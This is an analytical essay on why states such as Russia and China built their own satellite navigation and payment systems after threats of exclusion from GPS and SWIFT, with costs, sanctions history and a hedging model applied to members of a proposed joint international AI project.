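# Building duplicate systems after threats of exclusion from shared infrastructure

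## Shared networks and the power to exclude

Many states rely on networks that one government, or a small group of governments, can deny to them. The United States runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), which phones, ships and missiles all over the world use to find their position. Banks in more than 200 countries send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that must obey Belgian and European Union law and has also given in to American threats. Such a network is shared infrastructure, and the state or group that can cut others off from it is the controller.

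A state that relies every day on a network another government can switch off has to decide whether to pay for its own. A separate network is expensive and often worse, at least at first, than the shared one, which is cheap and usually works well. Even so, Russia, China and the European Union all built satellite navigation systems, Russia and China built payment systems, and members of Intelsat, the international organisation that once ran shared communications satellites, launched satellites of their own. Fear of exclusion partly explains these projects, as do military needs, industrial policy and prestige. Some of the projects began before anyone had been threatened with exclusion.

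Members of a joint AI project would face the same choice. In this proposed organisation, several states would together fund, govern and use frontier AI development. A member worried about losing access could keep a parallel national programme, meaning frontier AI capacity under its own control.

### How satellite navigation works

GPS consists of 24 or more satellites some 20,350 km above the Earth, each of which circles the planet twice a day. Every satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver notes when the signal arrives and works out how far away the satellite is, using the formula in *How GPS Works*, a US government poster:

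distance = c × (t₂ − t₁)

Here c is the speed of light, t₁ the time of broadcast and t₂ the time of arrival. Three such distances would normally be enough to fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect. But light covers about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, and receivers contain cheap clocks. The satellites' own clocks are accurate to within three billionths of a second, according to NIST, the US standards institute, which corresponds to less than a metre. The receiver's error is far larger, but it is the same for every signal that arrives at a given moment, so the receiver can treat it as one more unknown. That makes four unknowns, as Scientific American explains: three coordinates and the clock error. Four satellites supply the four equations:

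dᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b, for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

where dᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ the satellite's position, x the receiver's position and b the error of the receiver's clock.

A receiver can calculate its position from satellites with different owners. Four global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) are in service: the American GPS, the Russian GLONASS, the European Galileo and the Chinese BeiDou. Each keeps its own time, so a receiver that mixes them has to correct for the offsets between their clocks. Each extra satellite then adds an equation to the calculation, which helps most where tall buildings hide much of the sky. *BeiDou* (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, 2022) dates the first phones and car navigation sets that combined GPS with GLONASS to 2011 and describes devices that track several systems as common today. The owner of such a phone might not notice the loss of one constellation.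 Armed forces cannot combine systems as freely, because each system reserves its protected signal for its owner and a few chosen partners.

The United States has had two ways of limiting what others get from GPS. Under one of them, Selective Availability, the Department of Defense deliberately degraded the civilian signal. A navigation textbook on O'Reilly gives the specified error as 100 metres horizontally and 156 vertically, while Millner and colleagues put the added error at 50 and 100. President Bill Clinton ended the practice on the night of 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers everywhere immediately became accurate to 10 to 20 metres or better.

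The US government could not apply Selective Availability to a single region, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), so degrading the signal for an enemy also degraded it for American civilians. When Clinton (2000) announced the end of the practice in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, he said the United States could now "selectively deny GPS signals on a regional basis" instead when its security was at stake. A provision of US law on GovInfo also directs the Secretary of Defense to develop ways of preventing hostile use of GPS in a particular area without hindering peaceful use elsewhere. Jamming is one way to do this, and it can block signals from foreign satellites as well as American ones. Owning satellites therefore protects a state against an operator who withholds the signal, but much less against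 an enemy with a jammer nearby.

In September 2007 the US government went further and announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the degradation feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website. That made the end of deliberate degradation hard to reverse. But the United States still controlled the satellites and the protected signal, and it could still deny GPS in a particular region. Foreign military planners preparing for a war in which the United States might take the other side would have noticed this.

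### How money crosses a border

Payments are harder to duplicate than navigation signals, because a payment passes through several separate systems. Suppose that a firm in Kazakhstan owes a supplier in Brazil one million dollars. Few central banks let foreign banks without a local presence use their domestic payment systems, so the two commercial banks need help from banks in the United States. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, describe the general pattern, which in this case runs as follows:

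1. The firm instructs its bank in Kazakhstan to pay, and the bank debits the firm's account.
2. The Kazakh bank keeps dollars in an account at a bank in New York, its correspondent. It sends the correspondent a message with instructions to pay the Brazilian bank's own correspondent in New York.
3. The Kazakh bank's correspondent checks the payment against American rules on sanctions and money laundering, then debits the account.
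4. The two New York banks settle with each other through an American payment system. On Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, the central bank lowers one bank's balance and raises the other's, one payment at a time. A private clearing house, CHIPS, offers another route, on which banks can offset what they owe one another and so move less money.
5. The Brazilian bank's correspondent credits the Brazilian bank's account and notifies it by message, and the Brazilian bank credits the supplier.

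SWIFT carries the financial messages between these banks. It holds no deposits, and it does not clear payments (work out what the banks owe one another) or settle them (move the funds). The million dollars sits in correspondent accounts and never leaves the books of institutions under American law.

A state that builds its own messaging network therefore replaces only the messages. Its banks can send payment instructions to New York by a new route, but a correspondent bank there must still debit a dollar account, and it will refuse if American sanctions forbid the payment. Messaging is also the easier part to copy because SWIFT's message formats are public, as Cipriani and colleagues point out, so no sanction can stop another network from using them. To escape dollar clearing, the buyer and seller must agree on a different currency, with its own accounts and means of settlement, which many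 traders would rather not do. At the end of 2020 the dollar accounted for 39 per cent of the value of payments over SWIFT and 86 per cent of the value of trade finance. It is still on one side of 89 per cent of foreign exchange trades, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* (2026).

Another difference from satellite navigation is that a new payment network is useless to a bank until the banks it wants to pay have joined, whereas a single receiver can use a new satellite constellation as soon as it starts to broadcast. Users therefore join networks that others already use, and splitting one network into several leaves each less useful than the original, a loss known as fragmentation.

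SWIFT was created partly out of fear of depending on someone else's network. In the early 1970s Citibank developed its own messaging system, MARTI, and tried to impose it on the banks it dealt with. European banks feared an American monopoly over financial information. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative that no single bank would own. They put the headquarters near Brussels, partly to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. The founders meant SWIFT to protect them from control by one bank, but by 2020 more than 11,000 institutions were using it, and governments could use it to exclude banks.

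### Surveillance and denial

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) gave this use of shared networks its name. It argues that new users connect to the best-connected points in a network, so traffic comes to flow through a few hubs, most of them in the United States and Europe. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal or physical control of the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies suited to the purpose. The United States, for example, has collected vast amounts of foreign data from internet companies on its soil, but it had no comparable means of making those companies cut other countries off.

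Governments used SWIFT for surveillance before they used it to deny access. An international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to SWIFT's records in 1992, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's data centre in Virginia, which held a copy of the records, and at first obtained every message from whole periods. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2006. The Europeans then negotiated limits on how the US could use the data, and SWIFT set up a separate European processing zone, which most countries chose to join. GPS doesn't let its controller monitor users this way, because an ordinary receiver sends nothing back.

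Iranian banks are the main example of users being denied access. According to SWIFT's annual report for 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions were using the network. In January 2012 an American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, publicly accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would let the US government sanction SWIFT. The EU had its own worries about the nuclear programme, and on 15 March the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibited the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to Iranian entities already on the EU's sanctions list. Swift (2012) announced the same day that it would disconnect the listed banks on 17 March, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks*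 (2012) put their number at about 30, and Iran's central bank was among them.

It is hard to establish how much damage the cutoff did by itself. Farrell and Newman quote an EU official who thought it could cripple Iran's banking sector. They also report that Iran's foreign minister made the return to SWIFT a priority in the nuclear talks, though the remark they quote from him is about sanctions in general. The summary in Sanctio's *Council Regulation (EU) No 267/2012* shows that the messaging ban also fell on banks whose European assets the EU had already frozen, and a bank has little use for payment messages to places where it can't move its money. The case is good evidence that the United States and Europe could use the chokepoint together, but weaker evidence that the loss of messaging caused the harm.

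SWIFT reconnected Iranian banks in 2016, after the nuclear agreement. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and gave SWIFT six months to disconnect them again or face sanctions. The EU had stayed in, and no European law required SWIFT to comply. SWIFT disconnected the banks anyway, citing the stability of the financial system. For a government wondering whether its own banks were safe, this was arguably more worrying than the first disconnection, because it suggested that European law and goodwill were not enough to protect them from US pressure. Western governments discussed the same measure against Russia in 2014 and applied it to some Russian banks in 2022.

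### What a duplicate buys

Farrell and Newman expected the targets of such measures, and states that fear becoming targets, to look for ways around the hubs. One way is to build a duplicate, a separately controlled system that does some or all of the work of the shared one. Most owners keep using the original as well. For them the duplicate is a hedge, money spent now to limit the loss if the controller later cuts off access. Cipriani and colleagues see SWIFT's rivals this way. They write that none has been especially successful so far, but that the short-run aim may be only to gain experience and have a backup.

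A duplicate's value as a backup depends on its replacement share, the fraction of the shared system's value that it could supply after a cutoff. Suppose a network is worth 100 a year to a state, and the state's own version could supply 30. The replacement share is then 30 per cent, and the state loses 70 if excluded instead of 100. The share can be low even when the copy is technically perfect. A messaging network that reproduced every function of SWIFT would still have a small replacement share for a country that trades in dollars if American correspondent banks refused to serve its banks.

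As plain insurance, a duplicate is worth its price when

p × r × V > k

where p is the chance that the state is cut off in a given year, r the replacement share, V the yearly value of the shared network and k the yearly cost of the duplicate. With the figures above and a 5 per cent chance of a cutoff, the state should pay no more than 1.5 a year. A government that spends ten times as much either thinks a cutoff far more likely or wants the system for other reasons.

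One of those reasons is bargaining. A state's outside option is what it can still get if it refuses the controller's demands and loses access. In the example, that is the 30 from the duplicate plus whatever the state can arrange through third countries or older technology. The better the outside option, the less the controller can demand, even if the cutoff never comes. The formal model of coercion, presented later with the comparison of the cases, makes this more exact.

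### The restraint a joint AI project is supposed to provide

In the cases so far, the power to exclude looks like a danger to whoever depends on the network, but for a joint AI project it is also part of the attraction. The restraining effect of such a project is how much reason membership gives states not to race, attack the project or leave it. This effect is supposed to work through three channels.

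The simplest argument for a joint AI project is that if all the states that would otherwise compete to build the most capable AI take part, none of them has to cut corners on safety for fear that another will get there first. This holds only as long as the project includes all the serious contenders and none of them runs a second effort at home.

Membership is also supposed to deter sabotage, because a member that attacked the project would destroy an asset of its own. The political scientist Joseph Nye similarly argues that states hold back from cyberattacks that would damage themselves as well as their adversaries, which he calls entanglement. Millner and colleagues apply the idea to space, where they expect worldwide dependence on satellites to make every country more reluctant to destroy them. Both arguments are based on incentives, and neither has been tested in these works. Farrell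 and Newman, who cite Nye as part of a wider school of thought they disagree with, argue that dependence on a network is usually lopsided and stays that way. If they are right, entanglement would restrain the members that need the project most but have little effect on one that could manage without it.

The remaining deterrent is that a member that leaves, or that the others expel for breaking the rules, loses access to the project's models and computing power. This is the chokepoint effect, except that members accept it in advance. It deters a member only if its alternatives outside the project are poor, and a parallel national programme can improve them. Someone must also be able to cut off access. Unless the members design the project otherwise, that power would lie with the states that host the data centres, and the other members would depend on them much as Iran's banks depended on Brussels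 and Washington.

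## GLONASS: a rival military system that later served as a hedge

GLONASS is the oldest of the duplicate systems, and it did not begin as a response to a threat of exclusion. The Soviet leadership approved it in December 1976, more than a year before the first GPS satellite reached orbit, so the United States had no service to withdraw at the time.

The Soviet Union already had navigation satellites called Tsiklon, which it began launching in 1967 for submarines that carried ballistic missiles. A Tsiklon receiver needed several hours of observation to fix a position, which suited a slow vessel but made the system useless for guiding missiles. The Ministry of Defence, the Academy of Sciences and the navy therefore drew up requirements for a single system to serve forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and finished them in 1970. These requirements are older than GPS, so the armed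 forces wanted such a system anyway, although the American programme may have hastened its approval. Millner and colleagues instead treat GLONASS as one more Soviet imitation of American technology, because work on GPS began three years before the 1976 decision on GLONASS.

GLONASS could become a hedge against losing access to GPS only once Russians had come to use GPS. Soviet commanders could never have relied on a signal that the US Department of Defense controlled, least of all in a war with the United States, and in a loose sense this counts as exclusion. But they were equally unable to rely on American tanks, or on any other American weapon the Soviet Union matched, and matching those weapons was not a hedge against losing access to them.

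### Collapse and repair

The Soviet Union launched the first GLONASS satellite on 12 October 1982. Zak's *Deployment of the GLONASS constellation* dates limited operation to 1993 and the full set of 24 satellites to 1995. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Russia could not afford the upkeep. It launched no GLONASS satellites for three years after December 1995. Zak counts seven in operation by 2001 and six at the end of that year, while other counts for 2001 go as high as eight. Russian slides on the website of UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs, put the system's availability, the share of the time a user could get a good position, at 18 per cent in 2002.

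Simple arithmetic explains the collapse. A constellation of N satellites that each last L years needs N / L replacements a year. The first GLONASS satellites lasted about three years, so 24 of them needed

24 / 3 = 8 replacements a year,

or nearly three launches of the Proton rocket, which carried them three at a time. From 1996 to 2000 Russia managed two launches in all, with six satellites, when full upkeep required forty. Had the United States denied GPS to Russia in 2001, GLONASS could have replaced very little of it. The owner of a duplicate has to keep paying in the years when nobody is threatening it, because it may not have time to rebuild once somebody does.

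In August 2001 the government adopted a ten-year programme to restore the system, but officials repeatedly missed their targets. The head of the space agency promised in December 2001 to finish within three years. In 2004 the target was 18 satellites by 2007, the minimum for covering Russia, but only 13 were working at the end of 2007. A Proton failure in December 2010 destroyed three more satellites. Millner and colleagues date full capability to 8 December 2011, ten years after the low point. The new GLONASS-M satellites had a design life of seven years, so Russia needed between three and four replacements a year instead of eight. It could also now afford spares. Another Proton crashed with three satellites in July 2013, but in March 2014 the system had 24 working satellites and three in reserve.

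Russia's financial recovery during Vladimir Putin's first years as president explains the timing of the repair better than fear of losing GPS does. The United States had just made GPS more useful to Russians by ending Selective Availability in 2000, although it could still deny the signal by region. Fear of a cutoff was probably one motive, but the government also had wider aims. A 1999 decree had made the civilian space agency a second customer alongside the Ministry of Defence, and in 2006 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, described GLONASS as vital national infrastructure.

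### What it cost

The table combines actual spending from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Space Program After 2024* (2024) with earlier plans from Russian Aviation's *Roscosmos has received 330 billion rubles for GLONASS* (2011) and UN-SPIDER's *Roscosmos*. The dollar figures use the exchange rates of the time.

| Programme | Planned | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2011 | ₽117bn | ₽114bn ($3.9bn) |
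| 2012–2020 | ₽326.5bn ($10.8bn) | ₽268bn ($5.1bn) |
| 2021–2030 | ₽484bn ($6.7bn) | ₽158bn ($1.9bn) budgeted to the end of 2026 |

Russia spent 18 per cent less than planned on the second programme in roubles, but less than half the planned amount in dollars, because the rouble fell sharply after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. The weaker rouble mattered because GLONASS used many imported parts. The current programme looks worse off, since the 2024 budget plans gave it a third of its money for the first six of its ten years. The government has since merged all its space programmes into one national project worth ₽4.5 trillion, according to Interfax's *Russian Finance Ministry approves 4.5 trln rubles in funding* (2025).

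From 2002 to 2020 GLONASS cost about $9 billion, or some $470 million a year. Suppose that the chance of a cutoff was 5 per cent a year and that GLONASS could replace GPS completely. By the insurance formula given earlier, GPS would then have to be worth more than

$470 million / 0.05 = $9.4 billion a year

to Russia for the duplicate to pay for itself. For comparison, a deputy prime minister put the entire Russian navigation market at ₽12 billion, about $400 million, in The Moscow Times' *$10Bln Budgeted for Glonass to 2020*. Sales understate what navigation is worth to an economy, and they leave out most of its value to the armed forces. Still, insurance for civilian users can hardly justify the bill on its own. Military use and prestige probably account for much of it.

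### How GLONASS got into phones

Even a full constellation is useful only to people with receivers, and for years hardly anyone had one. Millner and colleagues note that adoption was slow even in Russia. The first commercial Russian-made car navigator to use GLONASS, which appeared in 2007, was bigger and more expensive than comparable GPS sets. The difficulty was partly technical. GPS satellites transmit different codes on a shared frequency, whereas the original GLONASS signals use slightly different frequencies, so a receiver for both needed a more complicated radio.

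The government started with users it could require to adopt GLONASS. A presidential decree of May 2007 made the civil signals free to everyone, and *GLONASS Status and Modernization* (Revnivykh, 2012) lists compulsory use in government and critical infrastructure among the principles of Russian policy. The government then turned to foreign manufacturers. In August 2010 Ivanov, by now a deputy prime minister, called for a 25 per cent import duty on GPS devices that could not also receive GLONASS, and the government planned to require carmakers in Russia to fit receivers.

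The first combined devices followed in 2011, from Garmin and several phone makers. It is hard to tell how much the threatened duty contributed, because the constellation was nearly complete by then and worth using anyway. Official pressure may have affected when the devices appeared more than whether they did. The duty would have applied only to sales in Russia, but putting one chip in every phone is usually cheaper than making a special model for one country, and the extra satellites benefited customers everywhere.

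The owners of these phones did not choose GLONASS, and few know they use it. Their phones use it alongside GPS, so the number of compatible devices is a very poor measure of how many people have left the American system. It does give some indication of what would happen after a cutoff, because a phone that already receives both could continue with GLONASS alone, though less accurately. The replacement share is therefore high for ordinary positioning, but close to zero for older equipment that receives only GPS.

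Militaries are the main users of GLONASS in place of GPS, because foreign forces can't count on the protected American signal. Russia agreed in 2000 to let China field GLONASS-guided weapons and in 2010 to share its high-precision signal with India. Russia's own armed forces have been less committed to the system, and in December 2012 they refused to take over responsibility for it from the space agency, the Jamestown Foundation reports. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds that Russian forces now make up for the weakness of GLONASS with consumer-grade receivers for GPS and BeiDou. The United States has armed Ukraine, but it could hardly deny the free GPS signal to Russian soldiers there without also denying it to Ukrainian users nearby.

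### Foreign parts and foreign ground

Owning satellites freed Russia from the American signal, but Russia still needed American and European components to build them. Navigation satellites spend years in strong radiation that ruins ordinary chips, and Russian industry made few chips that could survive it. Western electronics made up 80 per cent of the contents of the newer GLONASS-K and K2 satellites as first designed, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *GLONASS Program for 2021–2030* (2021). The share of imports in Russian satellites of all kinds had reached 42 per cent by 2014, the chief designer at their manufacturer says in GPS World's *Tough Times for Russian Navigation System*.

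Western governments restricted these exports from 2014. At the end of 2015, Russia ordered nine GLONASS-K and two GLONASS-K2 satellites. Each cost more than $90 million, compared with about $30 million for a GLONASS-M. Five years later, Russia had launched only one of the eleven. An embargo on parts works much more slowly than cutting off the signal, because the satellites already in orbit keep transmitting. The damage appears years later, when they wear out and no replacements are ready.

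Sanctions only partly explain the GLONASS-K delays, though. RussianSpaceWeb's *GLONASS-K (Uragan-K) satellite* records that in about 2002 the designers expected a first launch in 2005 and 20 satellites in orbit by 2011. The first flew in 2011, and only five more had followed by September 2025. The first six years of delay came before any sanctions, so Russian industry would probably have fallen behind its plans even without them.

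The date for doing without foreign parts has also slipped. In February 2021 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the state space corporation Roscosmos, reportedly promised Putin that it would replace them all by 2025. The manufacturer had given a date after 2026, and its chief designer later said 2030. Meanwhile, Russia has turned to China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Satellite Constellation Deteriorates, Increasing Dependency on China* cites a former cosmonaut who sees Chinese electronics as the only way to build more navigation satellites. If he is right, Russia still depends on a foreign supplier that could cut it off, though a friendlier one.

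GLONASS also depends on foreign territory. Ground stations measure each satellite's orbit and clock drift, and they do so better when spread around the world. In May 2012 Russia asked to build stations in the United States (eight, according to Euroradio's *Russia may stop GPS signal transmission on June 1*), and Congress responded with a provision against them in the defence budget law. On 13 May 2014, two months after the annexation of Crimea, Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, retaliated by announcing that Russia would suspend 11 GPS stations on its soil from 1 June (Interfax, *Rogozin*, 2014). He threatened to close them permanently in September if talks failed.

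The threat was weak because GPS did not need the stations. Physics Today's *Russia threatens shutdown of GPS receiver stations* (2014) explains that geoscientists used them to track small movements of the Earth's crust and that closing them would have no significant effect on the network. Bradford Parkinson, an emeritus professor at Stanford, said in RFE/RL's *GPS expert dismisses Russian threat to suspend operations* that the satellites would go on broadcasting and that Russia could stop the signal only by jamming it. According to TASS, Roscosmos announced on 1 June only that it had barred the use of the stations' data for military and other purposes outside the existing agreements. The stations stayed open for civilian work, and Spatial Source gives 31 August as the new deadline for the talks.

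Russia put tracking stations in Brazil instead, and in October 2014 it signed a memorandum with China. The two countries planned monitoring stations on each other's territory, according to slides from UNOOSA. By 2021 Roscosmos had 46 stations in Russia and 13 abroad, according to later UNOOSA slides. Russia could work around the American refusal because several countries could offer a suitable site, whereas few could supply the chips.

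### The constellation in 2026

GLONASS had 24 active satellites and four spares in early 2026 and was accurate to 5.6 metres, according to Military Periscope's *Global Navigation Satellite System (GLONASS)*. Interfax's *Roscosmos CEO* (2026) quotes the new head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, as saying that Russia had "absolute sovereignty" in navigation. Three months later he gave a larger error of eight metres and forecast that it would fall to 2.8 metres in 2027, according to Kalinina's *GLONASS Will Soon Determine Location to Within 2.8 m* (2026). Russian officials had already claimed 2.8 metres for 2012, so they have presumably changed how they measure accuracy.

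After a gap of 11 months, Russia launched another satellite on 24 August 2026. The day before, there were reports of drones heading for Plesetsk, the northern launch site (RussianSpaceWeb, *Soyuz rocket delivers fresh GLONASS navsat*, 2026). Two more launches followed, on 18 September (Podvig, *Launch of a Glonass satellite*, 2026) and 7 November (Podvig, *Glonass satellite in orbit*, 2026). Russia no longer names its military satellites at launch, so outside analysts have to infer what the rockets carried.

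Russia has reportedly launched nine GLONASS satellites since the start of 2021. A constellation of 24 would have needed about 14 replacements in that time, even if every satellite lasted ten years, the design life of the newest models. Old satellites have filled the gap by working past their warranties. One GLONASS-M from December 2006 worked until June 2017, and by May 2024 some 15 of the 26 active satellites were past their warranted life. A 2019 plan, reported in TASS's *Russia to orbit over 30 Glonass navigation satellites in 2021-2030*, called for 28 K2 satellites this decade, but only two had flown by the end of 2025. Russia is also developing satellites for high, elongated orbits. Six of them could cover Russia and its neighbours without the rest of the constellation, and the first is due no earlier than 2028.

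## BeiDou: China's satellite navigation system

China started later than the Soviet Union and with a more modest plan. In 1983 the engineer Chen Fangyun proposed a navigation system with only two satellites, which would cover China and its surroundings. Both would be in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same spot on Earth. Chinese engineers tested the idea in 1989 with two communications satellites, and official Chinese chronologies date the start of construction to 1994.

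Two satellites were enough because the user's set did not work out its own position. A control centre on the ground sent out a signal through the satellites, the set replied, and the centre timed the reply. From this it calculated the user's distance from each satellite, d₁ and d₂. It then took the height of the ground, h, from a stored map, which gave it three equations:

|x − s₁| = d₁, |x − s₂| = d₂, |x| = R + h

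Here x is the user's position and s₁ and s₂ are the satellites' positions, all measured from the centre of the Earth, and R is the Earth's radius. The equations have one solution in each hemisphere, and the control centre chose the northern one. The receiver's clock error did not affect the calculation, because a single clock at the control centre timed the signal's round trip.

The design was cheap but poorly suited to military use. Transmitting could reveal a user's location to an enemy, and the centre could answer only a limited number of users at a time. The operator also knew where every user was. Later generations added one-way signals like those of GPS. The table combines launch dates from Beijing Review (2009), a Chinese state magazine, with figures from *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023).

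| Generation | Launches | Satellites | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou-1 | 2000–2007 | 4 | China |
| BeiDou-2 | from 2007, regional service in 2012 | 15 | Asia-Pacific |
| BeiDou-3 | 2017–2020 | 30 | World |

### The missiles of 1996

Popular accounts trace BeiDou to a humiliation in March 1996. During a crisis over Taiwan, China fired missiles into the sea near the island, and the United States supposedly cut off the GPS signal that guided them.

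The earliest known source for this story is Chan's newspaper article *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, published in November 2009, more than thirteen years after the event. Chan quotes an unnamed retired senior officer, who said that the first of three missiles hit its target, about 18.5 km from a Taiwanese base at Keelung, but that "we lost track of the second and the third". According to Chan, no senior officer had previously said that the United States denied China the signal. Sewall and colleagues reproduce a longer version of the quotation, in which the officer adds that this was how the army decided to develop its own global system, "no matter how huge the cost".

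Later writers have often left out the uncertainty. The RNT Foundation, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, credits the incident with starting a 24-year effort that led to BeiDou in *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"*. Andrews calls the incident "alleged", but also quotes a statement that China decided to build its own system in 1996. These versions all appear to go back to the same unnamed officer.

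His account is possible, but the evidence for it is poor. Chan's article wrongly blames the crisis on a proposal for "state-to-state" relations that Taiwan's president made only in 1999. The officer's words are also odd, because a missile uses GPS to find its own position, while the launch crew normally follow its flight by radar or by radio signals from the missile. Losing track of a missile is therefore not the same as losing its guidance. The United States could not degrade GPS for a single region at the time. It could have jammed the signal locally, since it had sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, but a fault in the missiles might have looked much the same from the ground.

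Even if the officer's story about the missile firings is true, it can't explain why BeiDou began. The proposal was thirteen years old by then, and construction had started two years earlier. Sewall and colleagues also report that American precision bombing in the 1991 Gulf War had strengthened Chinese strategists' belief in the military importance of satellite navigation. The officer claimed less than the people who retell his story, since he spoke only of the decision to build a global system. If the firings hardened Chinese resolve, the effect took a long time to show. The satellites that China launched in 2000 still followed the old two-satellite design, which was a poor substitute for GPS in conventional missiles, and foreign governments didn't hear of a global plan until 2006.

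Another account fits the dates better. According to EurAsian Times, the United States blocked the GPS of a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, on its way to Iran in 1993, the year before construction began. But the evidence for this account is no stronger, and the same article dates the idea of a Chinese system to the 1980s.

China could see the risk of relying on GPS, an American system, in a war over Taiwan even without an incident to demonstrate it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2017), which advises Congress, lists ending the military's reliance on GPS as one of China's aims, along with building a domestic navigation industry and gaining prestige. Fear of exclusion was therefore a motive for BeiDou from early on, but not for GLONASS.

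### A paying partner in Galileo

China agreed to help fund the European Union's planned Galileo system before publicly committing to a global system of its own. Galileo was a civilian system meant partly to end the EU's dependence on GPS, and the EU wanted foreign money and customers for it. Formal talks with China opened in March 2003 and produced a draft agreement by September, according to Times Higher Education's *GALILEO*, which reprints a statement by the European Commission. The two sides signed the agreement in Beijing on 30 October. China promised about €200 million, nearly 6 per cent of the project's then-estimated cost of €3.5 billion. Agence Europe considered this not far below the shares of the largest EU states, and wondered why China wanted to take part when it was already developing its own system.

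The *Co-operation Agreement On a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2007) gave China access to research, manufacturing and markets, but not to the Public Regulated Service, Galileo's encrypted signal for governments. Article 4 left that signal, the system's security features and its critical controls to a possible separate agreement, so Europe did not break a promise when it later refused China the signal. The preamble praised the "advanced state" of BeiDou, so the Europeans knew that China had an alternative.

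In October 2004 a Chinese state body, the National Remote Sensing Centre, joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed Galileo's development from Brussels. China had set aside €70 million of its contribution for development and €130 million for deployment, according to Times Higher Education. Three Chinese experts moved into the Brussels office in April 2005. But the Chinese centre chose the contractors, and it gave work to a company owned by Chinese state firms, FlightGlobal reports. According to SpaceNews, China was to spend almost all of the money at home, on ground installations for Galileo and on building up its own navigation industry. That industry could also serve BeiDou.

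The partnership broke down in 2006. Control of Galileo was about to pass from the Joint Undertaking to a new public body, the Supervisory Authority, which would own the system and have some say over the encrypted signal. EU transport ministers discussed China's role on 9 June, and an official told SpaceNews they agreed at least that "we cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority". By December, officials were saying privately that China would not get the encrypted signal either. SpaceNews notes that Israel, Norway and Switzerland had also asked for the signal, so the question did not concern only China. But the United States had objected to China's participation on security grounds from the start, as *EU-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* describes, and most EU members were American allies.

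Meanwhile, Chinese officials had told the Europeans that they would expand BeiDou into a global constellation called Compass. They added that its encrypted signal might use the same frequencies as Galileo's encrypted signal and the future American military one. The overlap would give China some protection against jamming, because Western forces could not jam the Chinese signal in a war without also jamming their own. When the Europeans asked to discuss the frequencies, China refused to do so until it got access to Galileo's encrypted signal. The Commission estimated that redesigning Galileo to avoid the overlap could cost more than the €200 million China had promised.

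Europe had little to bargain with. Dinerman points out in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay* that it had no military alliance with China and only limited commercial influence there. The dispute was still unresolved several years later. In March 2009 a Chinese project manager, Jing Guifei, told SpaceNews that China would not slow its programme to wait for the talks.

China took part in Galileo through the Joint Undertaking and lost its place when the Supervisory Authority took over in January 2007. The International Herald Tribune blamed security concerns and the collapse of Galileo's plan to raise private money. The 2003 agreement had still not entered into force in August 2007. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited," Gongling Sun, a Chinese space official, later said in Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*.

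The sequence of events doesn't quite support the idea that Europe's refusal produced the global BeiDou. Chinese officials described Compass in the weeks before the June meeting. By then China had also ordered 18 to 20 atomic clocks from a Swiss firm, Temex, whose chief executive thought they were for about 21 satellites. Official Chinese chronologies date the start of work on BeiDou-2 to 2004, when China had only just joined the Joint Undertaking. The Chinese government also may not have had a single plan. Inside GNSS's *Galileo* reports speculation that the officials working on Galileo had little contact with the military circles that wanted Compass.

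The refusal probably influenced China's decision to extend BeiDou from regional to global coverage. Inside GNSS's *China's Compass/Beidou* reports that Jing was still stressing regional coverage in February 2008, and official chronologies date the start of the global BeiDou-3 to 2009. With full access to Galileo's encrypted signal and a vote on its use, China would have had less reason to pay for its own worldwide coverage. But it might have built a global system anyway, because in a war over Taiwan it could hardly have trusted a system whose other owners were mostly American allies.

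Partial membership in Galileo gave China the worst of the project's terms for independence, because the Europeans withheld the parts that a state needs if it fears exclusion. Paul Verhoef, who ran the Commission's Galileo unit, said that it wanted regional partnerships "without the EU ever giving up control over Galileo". A partner on those terms still depends on the controller and has good reason to maintain its own system. The partnership also paid for work that helped Chinese firms learn how to build a satellite navigation system.

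### Global service and its cost

China completed BeiDou quickly once it had settled on the design. It launched the first operational BeiDou-3 satellites in November 2017 and the last in June 2020, an average of nearly one a month. China has launched 64 BeiDou satellites since 2000, and more than 50 were in service in 2025, according to Ammon News' *China's satellite navigation industry valued at $80 billion in 2024*.

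China also did not remain as dependent on foreign parts as Russia did. The Swiss clocks it bought in 2006 were about three times less accurate than Galileo's, and Temex's chief executive expected Chinese scientists to match his firm's work within a few years. BeiDou-3 satellites carry Chinese clocks and exchange signals with one another, so a satellite on the far side of the world can get fresh data through one above China. The system therefore relies less on foreign ground stations, which Russia had trouble finding.

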